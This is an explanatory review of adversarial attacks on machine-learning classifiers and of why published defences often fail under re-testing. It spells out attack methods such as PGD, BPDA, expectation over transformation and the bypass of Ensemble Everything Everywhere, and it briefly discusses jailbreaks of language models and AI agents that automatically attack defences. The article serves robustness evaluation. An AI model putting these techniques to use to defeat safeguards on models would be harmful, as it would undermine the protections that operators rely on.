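# Why defences against adversarial input perturbations are unstable and narrow, and what could make them more robust

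## What is an input perturbation, and what is a defence against it supposed to do?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, small by some stated measure, chosen to make a machine learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. The input may be an image, a sentence, a sound recording or a computer program. Researchers studied the problem as early as 2004, when they examined how spammers could get messages past simple linear filters. Interest grew after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that alterations too faint for people to notice changed the outputs of leading image classifiers. A defence is any feature of the model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to keep the output correct despite such changes.

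The best-known image example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and shifted its pixel values up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although it looks the same to a person.

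Text classifiers fail in a similar way. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a model that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. The model classified a sentence about the "mood of optimism" in Soweto as world news with 57% confidence. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", it classified the sentence as science and technology with 95% confidence.

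People want defences for different reasons, and the reason determines which attacker a defence has to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three. The first is to stop people who profit from a system's errors, for example by getting malware past a scanner. The second is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. A system that fails once in a billion random trials will almost certainly pass a million of them, but a deliberate search may find the failure. The third is to measure how differently models and people work, based on how easily tiny changes mislead models that otherwise perform as well as people.

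### Threat models and measures

A threat model states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to change. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong answer, while a targeted one wants a particular wrong answer. In a white-box setting the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients, which show how the output responds to each part of the input, while in a black-box setting the attacker sees only outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that white-box testing has become the usual standard because it permits the strongest attacks and so measures a defence most accurately. Carlini and colleagues add a rule from cryptography, Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that designers should assume attackers know how the defence works. Designers may keep secret only things that are easy to replace and impossible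 to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change the input. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, the attacker must keep D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures distance. For images, D is usually a norm of the difference between x and x′. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a limit on it allows large changes to a few values if the others stay nearly the same.

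Researchers dispute whether such budgets describe any real attacker. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences study games unrelated to any specific security concern. They describe a range of limits on the attacker. Under the strictest, the attacker is given an input and must alter it undetectably. Looser limits require the attacker only to preserve the content or, looser still, to make the input look genuine, and under the loosest the attacker may submit anything. Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want to see the match and will tolerate cropping or a wide border, so the pirate need not stay within a small ε. Carlini and colleagues grant that norm budgets are "highly limited" but defend them as a minimum test,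 because a model that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. This is a good argument for using norms to reject defences, but a much weaker one for using them to approve defences.

Papers often report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, and attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Neither figure means much without its threat model, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing success rates across threat models or attack goals.

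### Why small changes add up

It seems odd that a change of 3% in each pixel value should overturn a confident answer. Goodfellow and colleagues explain it with the simplest possible model, a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. A perturbation η changes the score by w·η, the sum of each weight times the change in its input. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε does best by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. Each input then pushes the score the same way. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shift is

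ε × m × n.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 input values. Suppose the average weight size is 0.01 and ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one input value by ε shifts the score by only about 0.0003 on average, but changing all of them can shift it by 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the classifier decides between two classes by whether the score is above or below zero, the attacker can change the predicted class of every image whose score lies within 0.96 of zero.

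Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its effects on the output largely cancel out. If each weight has size 0.01 and the sign of each change is random, the typical shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. Choosing the signs makes the perturbation about 55 times as effective, and this advantage grows with the number of inputs. As a result, training on random noise gave little protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits. An undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the images they had attacked. Networks trained on images with random noise did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%, while one trained on adversarial perturbations misclassified 17.9%.

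The arithmetic above is exact for linear models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly near a given input, but the arithmetic alone does not establish this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption by computing exactly how a network behaves along a line leading away from an image. The network was markedly non-linear even within a small perturbation, and more so in the adversarial direction than in a random one. The adding up of many tiny changes is therefore at best part of the explanation for deep networks. The non-linearity also means that an attacker who computes the gradient only once may miss the worst perturbation.

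### Projected gradient descent

The one-look attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the model's loss (a number that is high when the model's answer is wrong) and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and looks again after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

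1. Choose a random starting point x₀ within ε of the original input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss L at the current point xₜ, with the model's weights θ and the correct label y held fixed.
3. Move each input value by a step size α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Return any value that has strayed more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection, written Π.
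5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps. A thorough tester also restarts from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ). Suppose a pixel value starts at 100, the step size α is 2 and the budget is 8, so the value may range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient for that pixel stays positive, the first step moves it to 107 and the second to 109, which the projection brings back to 108.

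Measured accuracy depends heavily on how hard the attacker searches. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to resist perturbations of up to 8 steps out of 255. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. With the same perturbation budget throughout, its accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Any published robust accuracy is therefore a ceiling, because it is measured only against the attacks that somebody tried, and nobody can usually compute the true worst case for networks of realistic size. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They did not rule out rare, isolated points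 with a far higher loss.

### What changes when the input is text

PGD needs inputs that can change by small amounts, which text characters cannot do, since there is nothing halfway between "d" and "P". Ebrahimi and colleagues instead used the gradient to estimate how much each possible character swap would raise the loss, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the model. The attack then searches for a combination of promising swaps. It was allowed to change up to 10% of the characters in a story but needed about 4% on average. It succeeded on more than 90% of the stories, even counting only errors that the model made with 90% confidence. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.5% to 85.7%.

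Limiting the number of changed characters works because people can still understand text with typing errors. Limiting the number of changed words works less well. Changing "good" to "bad" is a single edit, but it reverses the meaning of a film review, so a model should change its prediction. When Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only swaps between words with closely similar meanings and the same part of speech, they could mislead a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

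There is no agreed measure of "small" for text. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that two different sentences are never indistinguishable, and they list four limits that an attack might respect. They illustrate each limit with a change to Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that breaks it. Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, "Shall I compares thee" breaks the grammar, a version full of digits and stray symbols alters too many characters, and "Am I gonna compare thee" would make a reader suspicious. The choice of limits can decide the result of a test. TextFooler, a well-known attack that replaces words with synonyms, had success rates above 80%, but human judges did not on average agree that its edits preserved the meaning. When Morris and colleagues kept its search method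 but tightened its limits until the edits satisfied human judges better, the success rate fell below 20%. A defence tested against the original attack could therefore get credit for resisting edits that should not count as valid attacks.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to break its rules, and it need not resemble any innocent original. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, conclude that there is therefore no meaningful bound on the attacker, because the model should never produce harmful text whatever the input. Success is also harder to define. The attack success rate is the number of successful prompts divided by the number tried, but someone has to decide which replies are harmful. Researchers commonly leave that to a second language model, and Rando and colleagues note that many such judges count any reply short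 of a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

### The families of defence

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, an attack such as PGD searches for damaging perturbations of each example, and the model learns to give the right answer on the perturbed examples. In the notation of Mądry and colleagues, the goal is to find the weights θ that minimise the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over all perturbations δ within the budget.

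Input transformation changes the input rather than the model, for instance by compressing an image or adding noise, to try to destroy the attacker's pattern. Purification goes further by using a generative or filtering model to rebuild a clean input before classification.

A defence based on random edits with voting makes several copies of an input, changes each at random, runs the model on all of them and combines the answers. A perturbation that depends on exact characters or pixels should fail on most copies.

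Detectors are meant to recognise a manipulated input and refuse it. One simple detector for prompts measures perplexity, which is high for improbable text such as the gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request. It also flags some innocent prompts.

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the output for a given input. The guarantee holds however skilled the attacker is, but it covers only perturbations within that budget.

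### Two complaints: instability and narrowness

Critics of these defences make two complaints that are easily confused. The first is that a defence is unstable, meaning that its measured protection changes greatly with the attack settings, the random draws, the training run or the data. The second is that a defence is narrow, meaning that it protects only against the few kinds of perturbation its designers built it for or tested it against.

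Instability and narrowness need different evidence. To show instability, a tester keeps the threat model fixed and runs PGD for more steps, changes the random seed, retrains the model, or uses an adaptive attack, meaning one designed against the particular defence. To show narrowness, the tester leaves the defence unchanged and goes outside its threat model, for example by using a different norm or rotating the image. Carlini and colleagues insist on this distinction. If designers claim protection against ℓ2 changes of length up to 1.5, an attack with small ℓ∞ changes outside that limit may show that the defence has little practical use, but it "is not a break", because the designers did not claim protection against it. A defence can have one fault without the other. A certificate for a small ℓ2 budget is stable but narrow, while a detector may catch many known kinds of attack but fail completely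 once an attacker takes it into account.

Loose use of the word "unstable" makes the distinction harder to keep. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), applies it to defences that randomly alter a prompt, because the perturbation "walks randomly in the search space" and finding the best alteration is therefore a matter of luck. The survey reports no test of its own. Its remark concerns the search for an ideal edit and does not establish that the protection varies from one run to the next, because many of these methods combine the answers from several altered copies so that no single draw matters much. To show instability that matters to a user, researchers would need to run the same attacks on the same defence with fresh random draws and report how much the success rate varies.

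## Why have so many defences looked stronger than they were?

Between 2017 and 2020, four studies re-tested dozens of published defences with better attacks. Nearly all the defences gave less protection than their designers had reported, and many gave almost none. The studies mostly used the threat models that the designers had chosen, so these results are evidence of instability rather than narrowness.

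### Detectors and attackers who ignored them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors of manipulated images from seven papers. They considered three kinds of attacker. The least informed didn't know there was a detector and attacked only the classifier. The best informed knew the detector's weights. The third knew how the detector had been trained, but had to develop the attack on a copy they had trained themselves.

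Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against the uninformed attacker. The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. Against that attacker, five detectors added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections such as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

One of these detectors shows why the original test was misleading. Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class, "adversarial", to a digit classifier and trained it to put perturbed digits there. It caught 98.5% of the perturbed digits that Carlini and Wagner had made for the ordinary ten-class network. But when Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the eleven-class network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

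A detector that is a separate network sets the attacker two tasks, since the altered image must mislead the classifier and also pass the detector. Carlini and Wagner merged the tasks into one. They treated the detector's output d, which is positive for a suspicious image, as if it gave the score of an extra class:

score of "adversarial" = (d + 1) × the highest score of any digit.

The extra class wins if d is above zero, and some digit wins if d is below zero. An attack that makes a wrong digit win has therefore also got past the detector, and this attack again succeeded every time. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula often made a detector look much stronger than it was, so designers could try in good faith to evade their own detector and fail.

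Stacking detectors did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports attacks on several combinations of weak defences, including some whose parts seemed to complement each other. The combinations were not significantly harder to defeat than their components.

### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018 more designers were testing their defences with PGD and similar attacks, and giving the attacker full access to the model. These attacks use the gradient to search for harmful perturbations, so they can fail against defences that make the gradient unreliable, even though the perturbations still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) named this effect and described three forms of it.

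Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, usually because the defence contains a step that is not differentiable. For example, thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value with a row of ones followed by zeros, with more ones for higher values. With ten levels, every value above 0.6 and up to 0.7 becomes 1111110000. A small change to a pixel usually leaves its encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

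Stochastic gradients come from defences that make random choices each time they run. Xie and colleagues, for instance, randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next, but a tester can get round this by averaging the gradient over many draws.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence performs a very long computation, such as a loop that repeatedly adjusts the image. The gradient is then a product of many factors. A hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, while a hundred factors of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000, and neither extreme is useful to the attack. PixelDefend, which rebuilds each image with a generative model before classification, has this property. Partly for this reason, its designers dismissed the possibility of an attack through the whole system.

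### How a tester gets round a step without a gradient

Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the input through the model to get the loss. The backward pass works from the loss back to the input, multiplying by the slope of each step. If one step has a slope of zero, the gradient is zero from there back to the input.

Athalye and colleagues' remedy is Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. Suppose the defence first applies a non-differentiable step g to the image x and then a classifier f. The tester proceeds as follows:

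1. Run the image through the complete defence, including g, and compute the loss.
2. On the backward pass only, replace g with a smooth function that gives similar results. Many filters return an image close to the one they received, so the replacement can simply be "leave the image alone", which has a slope of 1.
3. Use the resulting gradient for an ordinary PGD step.
4. Repeat, usually for more steps than PGD would otherwise need, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

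In symbols, the tester approximates the gradient of f(g(x)) at x by the gradient of f at the point g(x).

A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Values of 104, 105 and 106 all become 96, so the true gradient at 105 is zero. With BPDA, the tester computes the loss on the rounded image but ignores the rounding when computing the gradient. If the gradient at 96 is positive, the attack keeps raising the pixel. With a budget of 8, it can raise the pixel from 105 to 113, which the defence rounds to 128, so a change of 8 in the original image becomes a change of 32 in the rounded one.

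Keeping the real step on the forward pass is important. When Athalye and colleagues replaced it on both passes, the attack did not work at all against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

The original thermometer encoding paper reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs for the encoding alone, with an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255, and 80% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. BPDA, which uses the replacement only in the backward pass, reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. The combined defence was therefore weaker than adversarial training alone, which gives about 50%. Its model had been trained on perturbations from the paper's own weak attack and had not learned to resist stronger ones.

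### The 2018 re-test

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box protection without a certificate. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model that each defence was designed for.

The random resizing and padding by Xie and colleagues was among the six. The classifier had kept 32.8% accuracy under the designers' strongest attack, and they thought that an attack over many more random choices would be "computationally impossible". An attack that averaged over random choices reduced accuracy to zero. PixelDefend's accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%. The attack on Defense-GAN, a similar method to PixelDefend but for handwritten digits, succeeded only partially, leaving 55% accuracy. One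 of the seven arguably should not have been tested as a defence, since its designers had proposed it for studying adversarial images and told the re-testers that they did not intend it as one.

The two defences that held up to their designers' claims both used adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues had 47% accuracy under attack. The accuracy claimed for the other was much lower, about 16%, even against perturbations half as large.

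Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random guessing finds harmful perturbations that the gradient-based attack misses.
- A larger budget does not give the attacker more successes.

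Each of these results would be very surprising if the attack were working properly. The second sign appeared in the designers' own results for thermometer encoding, where perturbations made on a different model reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

The signs are useful for catching a bad test, but their absence does not prove that a test is good. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but later researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as sufficient proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise this habit in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, a study of defences that inject random noise into a network.

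### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

Designers learned from these failures to test against adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defence papers that did so rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, chosen to illustrate different ideas. They broke all thirteen, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended model. They contacted the designers of every defence, and all who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

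Almost all of these defences had gone through some kind of adaptive test. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out what needed to change for the new one. Another was to maximise a loss that did not track the attack's success, so even the image with the highest loss could still be classified correctly. Designers also tended to build complicated attacks against complicated defences. Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks. They looked for the one or two components that each defence mainly relied on, wrote a loss aimed at those, and stayed as close as they could to plain gradient descent.

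"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) broke thirteen defences with existing techniques, which suggests that the problem by then was testing that was not careful enough, rather than a lack of knowledge. However, no single attack would have broken all thirteen, and the paper concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

In the same year, Croce and Hein (2020) took the opposite approach in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They saw that designers often tested their defences badly even when they tried to follow published guidelines, and they attributed this to the lack of a reliable test that needs no tuning. They introduced AutoAttack to provide one. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds.

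Two of the four are improved versions of PGD. Ordinary PGD's results depend heavily on its fixed step size. The improved versions start with a step size of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, they halve the step size and resume from the best point so far if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The second improvement concerns the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, depends on the probability that the model gives to the correct class, and its gradient vanishes as that probability approaches 1. Take a model that gives three classes the scores 10, 7 and 2. The first class gets a probability of about 95%, and the gradient is usable. Now multiply every score by 100. The model makes exactly the same decisions as before, but the probability is so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference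 of logits ratio, where "logits" are the raw scores. If the model classifies the image correctly, the loss is

−(highest score − second highest) / (highest score − third highest).

In the example this is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 2), or −0.375, and multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change it. The effect can be large in practice. One CIFAR-10 network still classified 79.7% of images correctly under the improved PGD with cross-entropy, but only 40.2% under the complete AutoAttack.

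The other two attacks add variety. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. Square Attack is a random search that uses only the model's output scores, so misleading gradients do not affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. Of the 49 without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported, and the gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The gap also exceeded 10 points in seven of the nine results for randomised defences. Some defences had no robust accuracy left, including one for handwritten digits that had reported 64.3%. Adversarially trained networks generally lost much less. The one by Mądry and colleagues, for example, fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

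The benefit of using different kinds of attack is clearest with k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues also broke. It sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept and make the output jump, which the designers intended would deprive attackers of useful gradients. They reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. In Croce and Hein's test, FAB failed on every image, and the two versions of PGD reduced accuracy to 40% and 32%. Square Attack, which needs no gradient, reduced it to 20%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.5%.

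Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack. AutoAttack has the same role in the RobustBench leaderboard. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard covers more than 120 models and lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest known accuracy under any attack.

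### A later case: Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere, which made it a practical question whether passing AutoAttack is enough. They reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had scored 59.5% at that budget. The new defence needed no adversarial training and used only one pass through the network for each image.

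The defence makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to several layers of the network each score the classes. A rule called CrossMax then combines the scores. It shifts them so that each layer's highest score is zero, shifts them again so that each class's highest score across the layers is zero, and takes the third-highest score for each class. This is meant to prevent an attacker who has misled only one or two layers from controlling the answer.

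The claims deserved to be taken seriously because the designers had run AutoAttack and had also shown that changing a blank image to raise its score for "cat" made cat-like features appear. Robust models often behave this way, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained their own copy of the defence with the designers' public code. They first checked whether the original attack could find harmful perturbations. They plotted the loss around an image and saw a surface full of spikes, which became much smoother when they switched off the randomness. They then applied a unit test devised by Zimmermann and colleagues, which retrains the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the budget, and then runs the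 attack. A sound attack should find that neighbour every time, but the original attack found it for only 60% of images.

The re-testers then built a stronger attack in stages. The main step was to compute perturbations on a copy of the model that used a plain average of the layers' scores instead of CrossMax, and then try them on the real defence. The figures below are averages over ten runs on 100 images.

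| Attack | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as the designers ran it | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaging gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The above combined with a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

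The starting point of 61.8% matches the results in the designers' code repository. The 72% in their paper came from larger models, trained for longer, that they had not released, so nobody has re-tested that figure. With a sample of only 100 images, the final numbers could be off by several points, but sampling error could not account for a fall of 50 points.

The first version of the re-evaluation was also flawed. It ran several attacks in succession and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output, so the final perturbations could be ten times as large as the rules allowed. After Fort found the mistake, Zhang and colleagues corrected it, saved the altered images to disk and had a separate program check them against the original images and the original defence. The defence still failed, but the mistake shows that claims to have broken a defence need as much checking as the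 defence itself.

### Can AI agents do the re-testing?

Careful re-tests take experts a long time, and new defences appear faster than experts can examine them. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work AI agents can do. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write a program that alters each image by no more than a fixed amount. The agent succeeds if the model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

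The benchmark has 24 exercise defences, which are published ideas rewritten as simple code for a self-study course, and 51 real defences, which are implementations from research projects. A combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Skill at the exercises did not guarantee skill at the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4 broke similar shares of the exercises (75% and 79%), but Sonnet 3.5 broke only 13% of the real defences, compared with 30% for Opus 4.

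In the first version of the study, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) recorded where the agents got stuck. The best agent on real code at that time, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running as a usable function from image to prediction. It obtained gradients for 22, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and with a PGD attack on 11. When a gradient existed but was no use for an attack, the agent never worked out how to repair it. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that the old version lacks. The survival of those 16 is therefore not evidence that they are robust.

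These scores come from 2025 models and do not measure what 2026 models can do. The benchmark's public results table, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, contains no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Related work suggests that newer models can do more. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents working without human help devised new white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes making such automated searches the minimum standard for testing a defence. Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks cannot be automated was fair in 2020 but now needs qualification.

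### Where standard tools still mislead

Testers who use a well-known attack may not be running the attack they think they are. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes AttackBench, which compared 102 attacks on nine networks, with the same query limit for each attack. It scores an attack by how close it comes to the best result of all the attacks combined, over a range of perturbation budgets. A score of 100% means that no other attack did better at any budget.

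The improved PGD from AutoAttack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The two implementations share a name but differ in details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. A designer who tested a defence with the second library could report a high robust accuracy in good faith. The original benchmark paper, *AttackBench* (2024), covered more than 800 configurations and found faults that kept many attacks from finding better solutions or running at all.

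Some researchers have proposed examining how an attack unfolds as well as its result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, tested this idea on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Durgule adversarially trained one network with a perturbation budget of 0.1 and another with a budget of 0.2. During a PGD attack, the average loss rose similarly for both and ended only about 12% apart. But at the larger budget, the first network's robust accuracy was 8% and the second's was 68%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not measure robustness.

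The conclusion may be right, but this comparison does not establish it. Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73% and 75%, so one would expect similar curves. The large gap in accuracy appears only at 0.2. The experiment does show that robust accuracy at one budget can be a poor guide to robust accuracy at another. The first network's accuracy fell from 73% to 8% when the budget doubled, which testing only at 0.1 would not have revealed.

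### What a convincing test needs

A vague claim of robustness is hard to refute, so Athalye and colleagues ask designers to state the accuracy, the norm, the budget and the attacker's access together. They also ask designers to publish their code and trained model. Re-testing can be difficult even when the code is public. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected defences for their benchmark, they found 211 suitable papers with public code but could run the code from only 46, and most of the rest still did not work after several hours of effort. Designers also should not limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence does not become more robust when an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

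The attack should come after the designers have finalised the defence, and if they change the defence in response, they need a new attack. The attack should target the complete system, including any filters and detectors, and include at least one method that doesn't use gradients. If the defence is randomised, the attack should average over enough random draws that adding more makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues needed about 100 draws.

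Testers should also count an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack. Suppose two attacks each cause errors on half of the images, but on different halves. Robust accuracy is 50% against each attack separately, but 0% against an attacker who tries both.

Testers also need evidence that the attack itself works. The unit test used on Ensemble Everything Everywhere provides this directly by measuring how often the attack misses a perturbation that is known to exist. A cruder check is to give the attack an unlimited budget, in which case it should always succeed. A defence that includes adversarial training should also do better than adversarial training alone, since Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations did worse.

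### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack within the stated budget refutes the claim made for that version of a defence, but it does not show that the underlying idea is worthless. Tramèr and colleagues say that some of the techniques they defeated might still help in another form.

A failed attack is much weaker evidence. It may mean that no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or that the gradient was useless, the loss was badly chosen, the library was faulty or the attacker gave up too soon. In Ensemble Everything Everywhere's own tests, AutoAttack failed on 62% of CIFAR-10 images, but the later attack broke most of those images. Failure counts for more when people with different methods have tried hard and have shown that their attacks work elsewhere. Adversarial training has this support, because re-testers who broke other defences took only a few points off its reported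 accuracy. An automated attack's failure counts for less with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which re-tested twelve language-model defences, notes that human experts routinely succeed where automated attacks have failed.

Only a certificate, which is a mathematical proof, can set a lower limit on robust accuracy. One of the digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested had a certificate guaranteeing at least 93.32%. AutoAttack left 93.96% of images correctly classified under the same perturbation budget, so no future attack within that budget can lower the measured accuracy by more than 0.64 points.

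## Can an image be made safe by adding noise to it or cleaning it first?

Two of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018 change each image before it reaches the classifier: one randomly resizes and pads the image, and the other, PixelDefend, filters it with a generative model. Researchers have since developed much stronger versions of both. These methods are attractive because the classifier needs no retraining, and because a method that removes any small perturbation can be designed without knowing which attack will produce it. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *ADBM* that adversarial training has neither advantage.

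### Averaging over random changes

A randomised preprocessing defence draws a random setting θ, applies a transformation t(x, θ) to the image x, and passes the result to the classifier f. The transformation may be a rotation, a crop or added noise. The standard attack, which averages gradients over several draws, is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. At each PGD step, the attacker draws m settings, θ₁ to θₘ, and updates the image by

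xᵢ₊₁ = Π( xᵢ + α · sign( (1/m) · Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(t(xᵢ, θⱼ)), y) ) ).

Suppose five draws give gradients of 3, −1, 2, −2 and 1 for one pixel. Their average is 0.6, so the attack raises the pixel. An attacker who used only the second draw, whose gradient is −1, would have lowered it. Averaging takes more computing time, since an attack with k steps and m draws per step needs k × m gradients.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that attackers often do not need EOT. They repeated five earlier attacks that had used EOT and succeeded every time, but they took only one draw per step. After they adjusted the size and number of steps, the attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against random resizing and padding, 200 gradients worked as well as 30,000. PGD takes many small steps with a fresh draw at each, so it averages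 over the draws even without EOT. Averaging within each step, as EOT does, helped only when the defence was very random. With heavy Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.5), an attack using 1,000 gradients reached its target class on 40.3% of images with 100 steps of ten draws, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw.

### Why getting used to the noise undoes the defence

The obvious response is to add more randomness. The defence BaRT combined 25 randomised transformations, and no one broke it for three years. But strong random changes also cause the classifier to make mistakes, so designers train it further on transformed images until it classifies them accurately. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence, because random changes cannot protect a classifier that gives the same answer whichever ones are applied.

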